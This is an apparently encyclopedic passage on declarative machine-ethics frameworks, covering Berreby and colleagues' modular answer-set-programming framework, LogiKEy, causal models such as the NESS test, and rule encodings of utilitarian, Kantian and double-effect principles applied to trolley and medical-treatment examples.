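# Declarative frameworks for representing and applying ethical principles in autonomous systems

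## What a declarative ethical framework is

A declarative ethical framework is a computer system that reasons about right and wrong from explicit statements. Its designers write moral principles separately from the facts of a situation, and a general-purpose reasoning program works out which actions the principles permit. A declarative program describes a problem and leaves a standard engine to solve it, whereas an ordinary program spells out the steps. Researchers have built such frameworks since the mid-2000s, mostly in machine ethics, the part of artificial intelligence that tries to make machines behave in ethically acceptable ways. The frameworks are intended for machines that choose actions without a person approving each one, in hospitals, in homes or on roads.

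### Writing a verdict in, or deriving it

The simplest way to make a program refuse an action is to label that action "forbidden". Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, criticised much of the earlier work in the field for doing something close to this. Their example came from *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic* (Pereira and Saptawijaya, 2007), a paper on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone acts in a way that kills one. Most people think that a bystander may throw a switch to divert the trolley onto a side track where one man stands, but may not shove a heavy man off a footbridge to stop it. The doctrine of double effect fits both judgements because it allows a harm foreseen as a side effect of a greater good but forbids the same harm as an intended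 means.

Pereira and Saptawijaya encoded the prohibition in two lines:

```
falsum <- intentional_killing.
intentional_killing <- end(save_men, i_kill(Y)).
```

The word `falsum` stands for a contradiction, so the first line rules out every scenario that contains an intentional killing. Under the second line, a scenario contains an intentional killing if it ends with the five men saved and the label `i_kill`. The programmers wrote `i_kill` into the outcome of shoving a person in the footbridge rules, and `ni_kill`, for a killing that is not intentional, into the bystander rules. The difficulty is that no rule derives either label from the course of events.

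Berreby and colleagues object that the moral appraisal then comes from statements about one case, and that a programmer must write a new program for each new dilemma. They add that such a program has no account of causes, and therefore none of responsibility, and that it cannot compare ethical theories. Some of these objections are too harsh. The 2007 rules do contain a chain of causes (throwing the switch redirects the trolley, which kills whoever stands on the side track), and they give a different label if the heavy object on the footbridge is a rock. The longer 2009 version of Pereira and Saptawijaya's *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic* also compares double effect with a "triple effect" principle, which permits acting *because* a harm will occur but not *in order to* cause it. The two principles gave opposite verdicts on one of the trolley cases. But the objection about the label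 holds, because double effect depends on whether a death is a means or a side effect, and a person decided which it was before the program ran.

Berreby and colleagues instead state a single rule for all cases: an action is impermissible if it causes a bad event that leads to a good one. The rule is not specific to trolleys or footbridges. A general engine traces the consequences of an action in each case and derives the verdict from them.

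This reduces the hand-labelling but does not eliminate it. In their worked example, about a doctor choosing a treatment, the programmers still had to write that curing displays helpfulness, that killing displays its opposite, and that the doctor's aim is to cure. They concede in their conclusion that the framework handles intention only implicitly. Programmers now label kinds of event instead of single outcomes, which is a real gain because one statement about killing applies to every treatment.

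### The parts, and what happens when one changes

The same parts recur in these frameworks under various names. Principles are general rules about permissible action. Domain knowledge covers the available actions, their effects, and the people they affect. A reasoning engine, which contains no ethics, combines the two to produce a verdict on each action. Ideally, it also provides an explanation, which can simply be the chain of rules and facts behind the verdict. Berreby and colleagues divide these parts more finely, into four models that the next section discusses.

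The doctor's case shows the benefit of this separation. The doctor has three experimental treatments. Out of 100 patients, Alpha cures 15 and kills 20, Beta cures 30 and kills 25, and Gamma cures 50 and kills 30; the rest are unchanged. The principle permits only the action with the best total result. If the good is defined as helpfulness, each cure adds a point, each death subtracts one, and an unchanged patient counts for nothing. Gamma scores highest, with 20. Berreby and colleagues then replaced helpfulness with respect for the right to life and kept the medical facts the same. Each patient whose right the treatment does not violate now adds a point, including those it did nothing for, and each death still subtracts one. Alpha scores 60, Beta 50 and Gamma 40, so the principle permits only Alpha, even though it is the only treatment that kills more patients than it cures.

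Many readers will find that second result odd, but they can trace it quickly because the decision to count an unharmed patient as a good outcome is made in a single rule.

### The ethical reasoner as a separate component

*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) describes where such a framework can fit in a working system. The paper presents LogiKEy, a framework and method for building ethical and legal theories on a computer. In this design, an ordinary AI planner proposes an action. Before the system acts on the proposal, a separate component called the explicit ethical reasoner receives it, along with pointers to the relevant data and a written ethical or legal theory. The reasoner returns a judgement on whether the action is acceptable, and an explanation.

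Benzmüller and colleagues use the example of a smart home that continuously processes personal data and is subject to European data protection law. If the home's planner produced a plan to store a recording of a visitor, the reasoner would need the law's conditions for lawful processing, written as rules, and the relevant facts, such as whether the visitor consented. If no condition held, the rules would yield "not compliant", and an explanation could start from the norm that failed.

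The reasoner examines the proposed action, not the computation that produced it, so this check works the same way whether the planner is a neural network, a symbolic program or a mixture. That is the main attraction of the design. But the assessment depends on the description of the action, and will miss any effect the description omits. Berreby and colleagues give their framework a similar job and add that an agent could use it to judge the behaviour of other agents. They leave open what an agent then does with the verdict.

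### Some vocabulary from ethics

Consequentialists judge an action by its outcome, so they must say what makes an outcome good before they can call any action right. Utilitarians say it is the happiness or well-being of sentient creatures, egoists say it is their own interest, and others say it is respect for individual rights.

Under deontological theories, some feature of the action itself at least partly determines its moral value. If a duty forbids lying, a lie is wrong even when it would do the most good. To apply a consequentialist rule, a program needs the effects of the action, often those of every alternative as well, and a measure of their worth. A purely deontological rule requires no measure of worth, though the program may still need information about what the action causes, as it would to apply a ban on killing.

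### Some vocabulary from logic

A fact is a plain statement, such as "Ann is a patient". A rule links statements, such as "if someone is a patient, their doctor owes them confidentiality". A set of statements *entails* a conclusion when the conclusion is true in every situation where all the statements are true. This fact and rule together entail that Ann's doctor owes her confidentiality.

A *model* of a set of statements is a situation in which all of them are true, and the set is *consistent* if it has a model. A *countermodel* to a claim is a situation in which the statements are true and the claim is false. Suppose a theory forbids both lying and helping a murderer, and its designer believes it always permits at least one action. A countermodel to that belief is a situation in which a murderer asks where his victim is hiding and silence would reveal the answer. In classical logic, an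 inconsistent set entails every sentence, so a prover can derive from an inconsistent ethical theory that any given action is obligatory and also that it is forbidden.

Classical logic also fits ethics badly because new information never removes an old conclusion. In everyday reasoning, people withdraw conclusions when they learn more. Someone who sees a neighbour's car in the drive may conclude that she is at home, then drop that conclusion when she sends a photograph from the beach, even though the car is still there. Logics that allow this are called *non-monotonic*. Berreby and colleagues chose one because a further option, an indirect consequence or an extenuating circumstance can overturn a moral judgement in the same way.

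*Answer set programming* (ASP) is a non-monotonic form of logic programming. The programmer writes rules and facts, and a solver computes the *answer sets*, the sets of conclusions that the program supports. The ban on killing that Berreby and colleagues wrote takes two rules, given here in simplified form with the names spelled out:

```
impermissible(X) :- action(X), causes(X, killing).
permissible(X) :- action(X), not impermissible(X).
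```

The sign `:-` means "if", a comma between two conditions means "and", and X is a variable that stands for any action. The first rule makes an action impermissible if it causes a killing. (The full version also tracks the simulation, the time, and the number and group of people killed.) The second makes an action permissible if the program cannot prove that it is impermissible. Here `not` means only that the program cannot prove a statement, which is weaker than the statement being false. If the solver is given two actions, waiting and pushing, with no consequences, it concludes that both are permissible. Once it is given the fact that pushing kills someone, it no longer concludes that pushing is permissible. The program therefore permits an action that kills someone if nobody recorded that consequence.

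A program can have several answer sets, or none. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019) write in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* that the program describes a problem and each answer set is a possible solution.

*Higher-order logic*, the basis of LogiKEy, is a typed logic that can quantify over properties and functions as well as over individuals. It can define identity, for example, by the formula

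x = y  if and only if  ∀P (P(x) → P(y))

where "∀P" reads "for every property P". No algorithm can decide every question that this language can express. Benzmüller and colleagues accept that in exchange for a single language that can hold many other logics.

### Origins

Machine ethics took shape as a field in the 2000s. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *The status of machine ethics*, report on a 2005 symposium where computer scientists and philosophers met to clarify what the new field was. Soon after the symposium, the philosopher James Moor distinguished *implicit* ethical agents, whose designers build good behaviour into them, from *explicit* ethical agents, which calculate what to do from a representation of ethical principles. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, argue for explicit principles.

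Their own programs were advisers. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, describe an early one called Jeremy, after Jeremy Bentham. It had the user estimate how much pleasure or displeasure each action would bring to each person and how likely that was, then multiplied the two and added up the results. Its successor, MedEthEx, advised health workers whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. It weighed avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. A learning program derived its principle, a logical rule, from four training cases and their mirror images, and the rule covered the rest of the 18 possible cases. MedEthEx kept this principle separate from the details of the case and from the procedure that applied it, so it already had the division described above.

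*Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics* (Ganascia, 2007) uses answer set programming to model a classic dispute over whether one may lie to a murderer who asks where a friend is hiding. The first of its three programs, modelled on Aristotle, picks the least unjust action. Lying and murder were both marked as bad but not ranked against each other, so half of the program's answer sets contained the lie and half the truth. The tie broke only when Ganascia added, without further justification, that lying is better than murder. The Kantian program accepts only maxims that everyone could adopt without destroying all trust, and it yielded the truth, even though this endangers the friend. The third program follows Benjamin Constant, Kant's opponent in the original dispute, who held that one owes the truth only to those who deserve it, and all of its answer sets contained the lie.

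Pereira and Saptawijaya's trolley programs date from the same year. Ten years later, Ganascia, with Berreby and Bourgne, published the modular framework, which replaced a separate program for each ethical theory with interchangeable parts. LogiKEy, published as a preprint in 2019 and a journal article in 2020, lets the designer exchange the logic as well as the ethical theory.

### What its proponents expect from the separation

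Proponents expect declarative frameworks to let people inspect a machine's moral assumptions, compare ethical theories on equal terms and reuse their components. These claims are about building and using such systems in practice, so they need support from worked cases.

Ganascia's programs about lying give some early evidence that declarative rules are useful to inspect. His Kantian predicate for telling takes only a speaker and a statement, while the one for Constant also takes a listener. From this he concluded that the two men disagreed about what speech is, a public act for Kant and a communication between particular people for Constant. Writing the programs made explicit an assumption that had been implicit in the dispute about lying. However, Ganascia was an expert reading his own code, and a hospital's ethics board might learn less from it.

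One can compare several theories by running them on the same facts, as the doctor's case shows, but the comparison does not yield a decision. With helpfulness as the good, the rule that requires the best total permits only Gamma, while the ban on killing forbids all three treatments. Dyoub and colleagues' main objection to the modular framework is that it judges an action by one principle at a time and does not specify what the agent should do when the principles disagree.

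Berreby and colleagues say their framework can model a potentially unlimited number of theories, but their paper illustrates it with a single dilemma. Benzmüller and colleagues offer a library of source files and cite successful student projects, from bachelor's to doctoral level, as evidence that newcomers can build on it. It would be a much harder test of reuse if groups with no tie to the designers adopted a framework for problems the designers did not choose.

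## Representing actions, consequences and causes

The modular framework of Berreby and colleagues has four parts. Two describe what happens and what causes what, without using moral terms, and the other two apply ethics to that description.

### The four models

The framework is a tuple of four models:

F = ⟨A, C, G, R⟩

| Model | What it takes in | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Action model (A) | The initial situation, the possible events, and the actions an agent performs | An event trace: which events occur and which facts hold at each time |
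| Causal model (C) | The event trace, and the preconditions and effects of events | A causal trace: which events and facts are consequences of which |
| Model of the Good (G) | Values or rights, and the events that promote or violate them | An assessment of events as good or bad |
| Model of the Right (R) | The causal trace, any duties, and the assessment of events if the principle needs one | A verdict on each action |

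If X is the set of actions that the agent tries out, the permissible ones are

Permissible(F, X) = { α ∈ X : A, C, G, R ⊨ permissible(α) }

where ⊨ means "entail". In the code, each verdict also carries the name of the theory behind it, so conflicting verdicts on one action can stand side by side.

Every principle relies on the action model (A) and the causal model (C). Berreby and colleagues keep the rules of the action model fixed but let the causal rules vary, because people define causes and consequences differently.

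### The event motor

The action model's general rules make up its *event motor*. They are a version of the event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986 for reasoning about the effects of events. They represent time as a series of whole numbers. A *fluent* is a fact that can change, such as "the train is on section 2". Each event has preconditions, which are fluents that must hold before it can occur, and effects, which are fluents that it starts or ends.

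An *action* occurs when its preconditions hold and an agent performs it, whereas an *automatic event* occurs as soon as its preconditions hold. Berreby and colleagues added automatic events to the calculus so that one action can start a long chain of events. The programmer describes a rolling train and a crash once, and the solver works out when each occurs.

In simplified form, the rules are:

```
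% facts that are true at the start
holds(F,0) :- initially(F).
% an event makes its effects true one step later
holds(F,T+1) :- occurs(E,T), effect(E,F).
% inertia: a fact stays true until an event ends it
holds(F,T+1) :- holds(F,T), not ended(F,T), not nonInertial(F).
% an automatic event needs only its preconditions
occurs(U,T) :- automatic(U), possible(U,T).
% an action also needs an agent who performs it
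occurs(A,T) :- action(A), possible(A,T), performs(A,T).
```

An event is possible at a given time if all its preconditions hold. Under the inertia rule, a fluent stays true until an event ends it, so the programmer does not have to list everything that each event leaves unchanged. For example, a person who is alive stays alive until an event changes that. A few fluents, such as the position of a moving train, are *non-inertial* and last for a single time point unless an event renews them.

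The full rules also include an index that identifies the simulation. The doctor from the previous section gives Alpha in one simulation, Beta in another and Gamma in a third, all from the same starting facts. Because all three histories are in the same answer set, a principle can compare an action with its alternatives.

### The causal motor

The event trace records what happened but does not yet link an action to its results. A crude way to link them is to compare the world before and after an action and attribute every change to that action. Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, give a case where this fails. If a hitman shoots one of the people on the tracks before the trolley is diverted, this method attributes that death to whoever could divert the trolley.

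The *causal motor* of Berreby and colleagues builds the link out of small steps:

```
% from an event to a fact
cons(E,T,F) :- occurs(E,T), effect(E,F), holds(F,T+1).
% from a fact to an event
cons(F,T,E) :- holds(F,T), prec(F,E), occurs(E,T).
% chains
cons(E1,T1,E3) :- cons(E1,T1,C), cons(C,T2,E3), T2>T1.
```

A fact is a consequence of an event if the event has that fact as an effect, the event occurs, and the fact then holds. An event is a consequence of a fact if the fact is one of the event's preconditions, the fact holds, and the event occurs, so dry wood does not count as a cause of fire if no fire starts. The chain rule joins these steps, and every finished chain begins and ends with an event.

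### A trolley case from time 0 to time 3

*Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2015) applies an earlier version of these rules to the trolley problem. The train starts on section 0 of the main track, five workmen stand on section 4, and an onlooker stands on a bridge. One person is walking on section 3 of a side track. The agent can throw a switch at time 0 or push the onlooker onto section 2 of the main track.

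If the agent pushes, the program produces this event trace:

| Time | Train | Onlooker | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Section 0 | On the bridge | The agent pushes the onlooker; the train runs |
| 1 | Section 1 | Section 2, alive | The train runs |
| 2 | Section 2 | Section 2, alive | The train hits the onlooker |
| 3 | On no section | Dead | None |

At time 2 the train could also have run on to section 3, but the programmers gave crashes priority over running. After the crash, the fact that the train is on the track no longer holds, which is how the model represents a train that stops. The five workmen remain alive on section 4.

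The consequence rules then connect the events:

```
push (0) -> onlooker on section 2 -> crash (2) -> onlooker dead
run (0) -> train on section 1 -> run (1) -> train on section 2 -> crash (2)
```

The push and the movement of the train both cause the crash, but only the push is an action, and the ethical rules apply only to actions.

The five survive because the crash with the workmen never happens. A chain of consequences cannot end in an event that never occurred, so the 2015 paper defines a separate relation, *prevents*. One event prevents another if it ends a fact on which the other depends (directly or through a chain of possible steps), all the other preconditions hold, and the other event does not occur. The crash with the onlooker prevents the crash with the workmen because it removes the train that would have rolled on to section 4.

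If the agent throws the switch instead, the train kills the walker at time 4. Throwing the switch prevents the crash with the workmen, and the walker's death prevents nothing. A rule against using harm as a means, such as the one in the doctrine of double effect, can distinguish this case from the other without anyone labelling a killing as intentional.

The switch run also contains a small modelling error. Throwing the switch moves the train to the side track, but at time 0 the train also moves forward along the main track, so at time 1 it is in two places. The solver then blocks the next move along the main track, and the duplicate disappears at time 2. The error is harmless here, but the ethical rules would not have excluded a wrong history.

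### Omissions and other people's choices

If the agent does nothing and the five workmen die, the causal trace in the 2015 and 2017 versions contains no action, so there is nothing to assess. Some other programs avoid this problem by encoding the five deaths as a direct effect of "doing nothing", but this brings back the hand-written link that the causal motor was meant to replace.

*Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2018) treats omissions as events. An omission occurs when an agent does not perform a possible action over which no other event takes priority. Its effects are the opposites of the action's effects, so omitting to turn off a light has the effect that the light is still on. In the trolley case, failing to throw the switch would have the effect that the train is still on the main track, and a causal chain would lead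 from there to the five deaths.

Under this solution, every action that an agent could have performed but didn't counts as an omission. An agent who could have done twenty things and did one has omitted the other nineteen. Berreby and colleagues accept this, and they take no position on whether letting someone die is as bad as killing. Because the trace lists actions and omissions separately, an ethical rule can treat them alike or differently.

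The 2018 paper also separates automatic events from other people's choices. If John harms Sam, John *causes* the harm. If John tells Pat where Sam is and Pat harms Sam, John *enables* Pat's action and Pat causes the harm. Similarly, one can *prevent* an automatic event but only *exclude* another person's choice, by taking away something the choice needs.

Once the program has found a link between a choice and an outcome, it can rerun the scenario with other choices. It asks four things:

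- Would the outcome have failed to occur if this choice alone had been different?
- Was this choice the only way to bring the outcome about?
- Would the outcome have occurred whatever anyone did, even without this choice?
- Did this choice make the outcome unavoidable?

The answers affect how responsible an agent is. A cook who lights an oven and leaves has made a fire unavoidable if they know that nobody else can get in to turn it off, but not if they expect the next baker to do so. Answering yes to the third question tends to reduce responsibility, but Berreby and colleagues doubt that it always should, because a gang member who kills on orders is still a murderer even if another member would have done it.

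To answer the last three questions, the program has to simulate every combination of choices. In one example, a man called Paul finds an injured driver, gives first aid, moves him to safety and calls for help. The program reverses each choice in turn. If Paul does not call, the driver recovers only partly and a new action, rehabilitation, becomes possible, which leads to another simulation. The method assumes that only one choice can be made at a time, so it cannot represent two people acting at once.

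### Two causes that are each enough

Lawyers often use the *but-for test*, under which an act caused an injury only if the injury would not have occurred but for the act. Suppose Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle while Billy stands by with a second rock, ready to shatter it if she doesn't throw. Suzy's throw broke the bottle but fails the test, because the bottle would have broken anyway. In 2015 Berreby and colleagues used this example to argue for tracing chains of events. In this case, Suzy threw and the bottle broke as an effect, while Billy never threw.

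Their rule gives a worse answer when both events occur. It requires a fact to be true after an event, but not false before it. If someone presses the "on" button of a lamp that is already lit, the rule treats the light as a consequence of the second press. In 2018 the same group left such cases to future work.

The later papers in this line allow simultaneous events. *ACE modular framework for computational ethics* (2021), where ACE stands for Action-Causality-Ethics, also includes several agents in its action model. It discusses how these features affect ethical assessment and allow a precise treatment of omission. Sarmiento and colleagues then supplied a new definition of cause for ACE.

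Their main example is a village that takes its drinking water from a polluted river, through a water plant that fails if pollution exceeds a limit. Upstream, one factory makes loudspeakers and another makes life-saving medicines. The medicine factory normally cleans its wastewater, but its treatment plant is broken, so either factory's waste alone is enough to exceed the limit. If both start production, neither counts as a cause of the loss of water under the but-for test, because the other would have caused it anyway.

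The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a different test for such cases. A condition is a cause if it is a *necessary element of a sufficient set* (NESS) of conditions that actually held. Although starting production at the medicine factory is not necessary for the loss of water, it is necessary for one set of conditions that is sufficient for the loss, namely medicine waste plus a broken treatment plant.

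Sarmiento and colleagues translate this into the language of states and events. Let S(t) be the state of the world at time t, and S(t) ▷ {e} the state that results when event e is applied to it. Event e at time t is a direct cause of a simple fact l at a later time t′ if and only if

- l is false in S(t),
- l is true in S(t) ▷ {e}, and
- l is true in S(u) for every u with t < u ≤ t′.

In other words, the event made the fact true and nothing undid it. The first condition covers the lamp example. For a compound condition such as "loudspeaker waste, or medicine waste and a broken treatment plant", the causes are the events that made true the facts in each minimal set that satisfies the condition. The causes of an automatic event are the causes of the condition that triggered it, so the program can trace causes back to an agent's action or the initial situation.

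When both factories start at time 0, the waste flows into the lake at time 1, the water plant fails at time 2, and the village is without water at time 3. Working back from time 3, the program identifies both launches and the broken treatment plant as causes. If the loudspeaker factory starts first, the lake is already over the limit when the medicine waste arrives. The medicine waste therefore didn't put the lake over the limit, so of the two launches, only the loudspeaker factory's counts as a cause.

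Sarmiento and colleagues implement the definition in answer set programming and state three theorems, for direct causes, causes through a chain, and causes of events. Each theorem establishes that the program derives a causal claim exactly when the claim is true under the definition. The program is therefore *sound* (it derives no false causal claims) and *complete* (it derives all the true ones). The theorems require conditions to be written as a list of non-redundant alternatives and to be neither always true nor impossible. The underlying model also assumes that time is discrete and that the outcomes of events are certain.

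This is a strong guarantee about the code, but it does not cover the description of the factories, which a programmer could get wrong, or whether Wright's test is the right account of causation. The definition also has no relation for prevention yet, so it cannot express that the switch saved the five workmen.

More recent papers also study causes in formal models of action. *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025) uses the situation calculus, a relative of the event calculus, and *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (2025) considers settings with several agents. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) considers hybrid domains, in which some quantities change continuously. The discrete model of Sarmiento and colleagues does not cover such domains.

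### How the definition of cause changes the verdict

Suppose the ethical part of the program contains a single rule: an action is impermissible if it causes the village to lose its water. The facts and the rule stay the same, and only the definition of cause changes. These are the launches that the program would forbid:

| Definition of cause | Both factories start together | The loudspeaker factory starts first |
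|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Neither | Neither |
| Consequence rule of 2017, extended to two actions | Both | Both |
| NESS test | Both | Loudspeaker factory only |

None of these definitions mentions harm, duty or blame. An auditor could not tell from the ethical rule alone which row the program would follow.

Leaving out a causal relation can also change a verdict. The 2017 framework represents consequences but not prevention. The doctor's case did not expose this gap, because a cure is an event that happens. In the trolley case, the framework would count the death on the side track but not the five deaths prevented. A principle that permits an action only if its good consequences outweigh its bad ones would therefore forbid throwing the switch. To count the five lives saved, a programmer would have to add prevention to the causal rules and then refer to it in the principle.

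Sarmiento and colleagues want the causal layer to be purely factual. They follow Wright, who divides a legal inquiry into three stages: whether the conduct was wrongful, whether it contributed to the injury, and whether other causes reduce or remove liability. Only the second stage is free of policy. They apply their definition of causation to an example in which a man is strapped into an electric circuit with three parallel switches. One person closes a switch at time 0. At time 1, a second person closes another switch while a third person turns on the power. The definition counts all three people's actions as causes of the shock. Sarmiento and colleagues considered excluding the second person, since the circuit was already complete apart from the power, but decided that this would mix responsibility into causation.

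That division is reasonable in a court, which goes on to consider what reduces liability, but a simple ban has no such later stage. If a rule makes an action impermissible whenever it causes a shock, everyone on the list of causes has acted impermissibly, including the person whose switch made no difference.

The treatment of enabling has the same effect on the old dispute about the murderer at the door. Someone who truthfully says where the victim is hiding enables the murderer to kill. By the letter of the 2017 definition, the killing is a consequence of the answer, because a fact can lead to any event that depends on it, including another person's action. A ban on causing a killing would therefore forbid the truth. The 2018 definition stops the chain at the murderer's own choice, as the legal philosophers Michael Moore, H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré would, and the ban permits the truth.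 Berreby and colleagues then show that one extra rule restores the link:

```
causes(E,U) :- enables(E,I), causes(I,U).
```

In this rule, *I* stands for another agent's choice. The rule is a simplified version of John Gardner's view that complicity in a wrong is a cause of it. With the rule in the causal layer, the ban again forbids the truthful answer.

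## Encoding theories of the good and the right

A causal trace lists an action's effects but does not rank a cure above a death. In the framework of Berreby and colleagues, the model of the Good provides this ranking through rules that label events good or bad and give them weights. The model of the Right then applies moral principles to the result.

### Two definitions of the good

The framework can define the good through rights or through values. The rights version follows what the philosopher Robert Nozick called a "utilitarianism of rights", on which the best outcome is the one with the fewest violations. Nozick rejected this view and thought of rights as limits on what anyone may do, not as a count of violations to minimize. In the values version, an event is good if it displays something desirable, such as helpfulness.

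In the rules below, slightly simplified, E is an event, X is the number of people it involves, and M is a right or a value. Berreby and colleagues call rights and values *modalities*.

```
% rights
bad(E,X,M)  :- right(M), involves(E,X), negates(E,M).
good(E,X,M) :- right(M), involves(E,X), not negates(E,M).
% values
good(E,X,M) :- value(M), involves(E,X), displays(E,M).
bad(E,X,M)  :- value(M), involves(E,X), displays(E,opposite(M)).
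```

Under the rights rules, an event that involves people is bad if it negates the right and good if it doesn't, so no such event is neutral. A haircut does not negate the right to life, so it counts as good with respect to that right, and exactly as good as pulling one person out of a river. The value rules allow neutral events, because an event that displays neither helpfulness nor its opposite gets no label.

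### How much an event counts

Each good or bad aspect of an event receives a number:

number of people × group weight × modality weight

An event's weight is the sum of the numbers for its good aspects minus the sum for its bad ones. The group weight expresses how much the affected people count. For example, Berreby and colleagues suggest that saving children might matter more than saving adults. The modality weight ranks the rights and values, so life can count for more than property.

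Suppose an event helps four people and is impolite to three others. Everyone has a group weight of 1, helpfulness has a weight of 2, and politeness has a weight of 1. The weight of the event is 4 × 1 × 2 − 3 × 1 × 1 = 5. The weight of an action is the sum of the weights of the events it causes.

### Five principles about consequences

As with the ban on killing, each principle states only what is impermissible, and the program permits the rest. These are the five consequentialist ones, without the indices for time and simulation:

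```
% purely detrimental actions
impermissible(pureBad,A) :- badCons(A), not goodCons(A).
% least bad consequence
impermissible(leastBad,A1) :- worstCons(A1,E1), worstCons(A2,E2),
                              worse(E1,E2), A1 != A2.
% benefits against costs
impermissible(benCosts,A) :- weightAct(A,N), N < 0.
% act utilitarianism
impermissible(actUti,A1) :- weightAct(A1,N1), weightAct(A2,N2), N1 < N2.
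% rule utilitarianism
impermissible(ruleUti,A) :- instance(A,R), weightRule(R,N), N < 0.
```

The ban on *purely detrimental actions* applies to an action with at least one bad consequence and no good ones. It is very lenient, since a treatment that killed 99 patients and cured one would be permitted. Berreby and colleagues intend it as a supplement to other principles.

The principle of *least bad consequence* forbids an action if its worst consequence is worse than the worst consequence of some other available action. Such a rule is usually used for decisions under uncertainty, where a cautious agent assumes that each option will turn out as badly as it can. In this framework, however, outcomes are certain, so the rule compares the worst of several consequences that will all occur, which is a different and less familiar idea.

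*Benefits against costs* forbids an action if the weights of everything it causes add up to a negative total. *Act utilitarianism* uses the same totals but forbids an action whenever another one has a higher total.

A *rule utilitarian* first asks which general rules would have the best consequences if everyone, or nearly everyone, followed them, and then judges each act by those rules. If "do not steal" is such a rule, stealing food for a starving child is wrong even when it does more good than harm. In the program, the designer states which actions are instances of which rule. For each rule, the solver adds up the totals of all its instances and forbids them all if the sum is negative.

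### Two principles about duties

A *code of conduct* lists forbidden or required acts. Berreby and colleagues give the example of a ban on killing, which applies regardless of how many patients are cured.

The other duty-based principle is Kant's *formula of the end in itself*, which forbids treating a person merely as a means to some other end. The encoding is:

```
impermissible(kant,A) :- causes(A,E), involves(E,X), not aim(A,E).
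```

An action is impermissible if it causes an event that involves at least one person and is not an aim of the action. The designer specifies the aims by hand.

The next section covers the framework's eighth principle, the doctrine of double effect, which combines a duty with a weighing of consequences.

### The doctor's three treatments

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *Cadre Déclaratif Modulaire pour Représenter et Appliquer des Principes Éthiques*, use what they admit is a toy example to show how widely ethical assessments can differ. A doctor must choose one of three treatments, Alpha, Beta or Gamma, for 100 patients. Gamma cures 50 patients and kills 30, and 30 of those cured recover only because each receives an organ from one of the patients killed. This dependence matters for some principles. The code lists a further cure among the effects of a killing in the Gamma group,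 so the causal trace runs from the treatment to the deaths and from the deaths to these cures.

All group and modality weights are 1. The designers file all three treatments under one rule, giving "uncertain cures", and state that the doctor's aim is to cure. The totals follow directly:

| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged | Total for helpfulness | Total for the right to life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
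| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | 15 − 20 = −5 | 15 + 65 − 20 = 60 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | 30 − 25 = +5 | 30 + 45 − 25 = 50 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | 50 − 30 = +20 | 50 + 20 − 30 = 40 |

Act utilitarianism switches from Gamma to Alpha because the right to life makes cures irrelevant. If k patients die, the total is (100 − k) − k, or 100 − 2k, regardless of how many survivors recover. The action with the fewest deaths therefore has the best total.

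Berreby and colleagues report these verdicts, where "yes" means permissible. The first three columns of verdicts use helpfulness as the good, and the last three use the right to life.

| Principle | Alpha (help) | Beta (help) | Gamma (help) | Alpha (life) | Beta (life) | Gamma (life) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely detrimental actions | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Least bad consequence | yes | no | no | yes | no | no |
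| Benefits against costs | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Act utilitarianism | no | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Rule utilitarianism | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Code of conduct (no killing) | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Kant's formula | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Double effect | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no |

Changing the definition of the good alters three of the eight rows. The ban on killing and the Kantian rule do not depend on that definition. Under either definition, no treatment is purely detrimental, because each cures someone, and the worst consequence is a block of 20, 25 or 30 deaths. Rule utilitarianism adds the three treatments together, for a total of +20 or +150 depending on the definition, and permits them all. When the good is helpfulness, it permits Alpha even though Alpha kills more patients than it cures, because Gamma's surplus outweighs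 Alpha's deficit.

The ban on killing and the Kantian rule leave the doctor with no permissible treatment. A year later, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia published a longer French version of the work, *Cadre déclaratif modulaire d’évaluation d’actions selon différents principes éthiques*, which explains when this can happen. A principle that applies a fixed test can reject every option, whereas one that ranks the options and keeps the best, such as act utilitarianism, always permits at least one.

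They also call one principle *more demanding* than another if, in every situation, the second permits every action that the first permits. Weighing benefits against costs is therefore more demanding than the ban on purely detrimental actions. This ordering assumes that every harm has a positive weight. If some group had a weight of zero, an action that only harmed its members would total zero and pass the supposedly stricter test.

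### Does the Kantian rule capture Kant?

Kant's formula forbids using people merely as a means. Gamma clearly violates it, since 30 of its patients supply organs for others. Nobody uses the 20 patients who die under Alpha or benefits from their deaths. The rule does not distinguish these cases because it checks only whether an event involving people is an aim of the action. If the event is not an aim, the rule counts those people as used merely as a means.

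The rule as printed in 2017 is even stricter. It would prohibit a treatment that cured 99 patients and left one as ill as before, because the unchanged patient also takes part in an event that is not the doctor's aim. Yet it does not prohibit a poisoning meant to kill, which Kant would condemn, because the victim's death is an aim of the action.

In the 2018 version, Berreby and colleagues count a person as involved only if the event is bad for them, and they call this a first approximation. This restriction removes the problem with unchanged patients, but it does not separate Alpha from Gamma or catch the poisoner.

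A closer rule would test whether harm to someone leads to the action's aim. The framework already has the information this requires, because the causal trace links Gamma's deaths to 30 of its cures and Alpha's deaths to none. The rule would still need some notion of consent, since a living donor who agrees to give a kidney serves as a means but not *merely* as one.

### Verdicts that depend on the list of options

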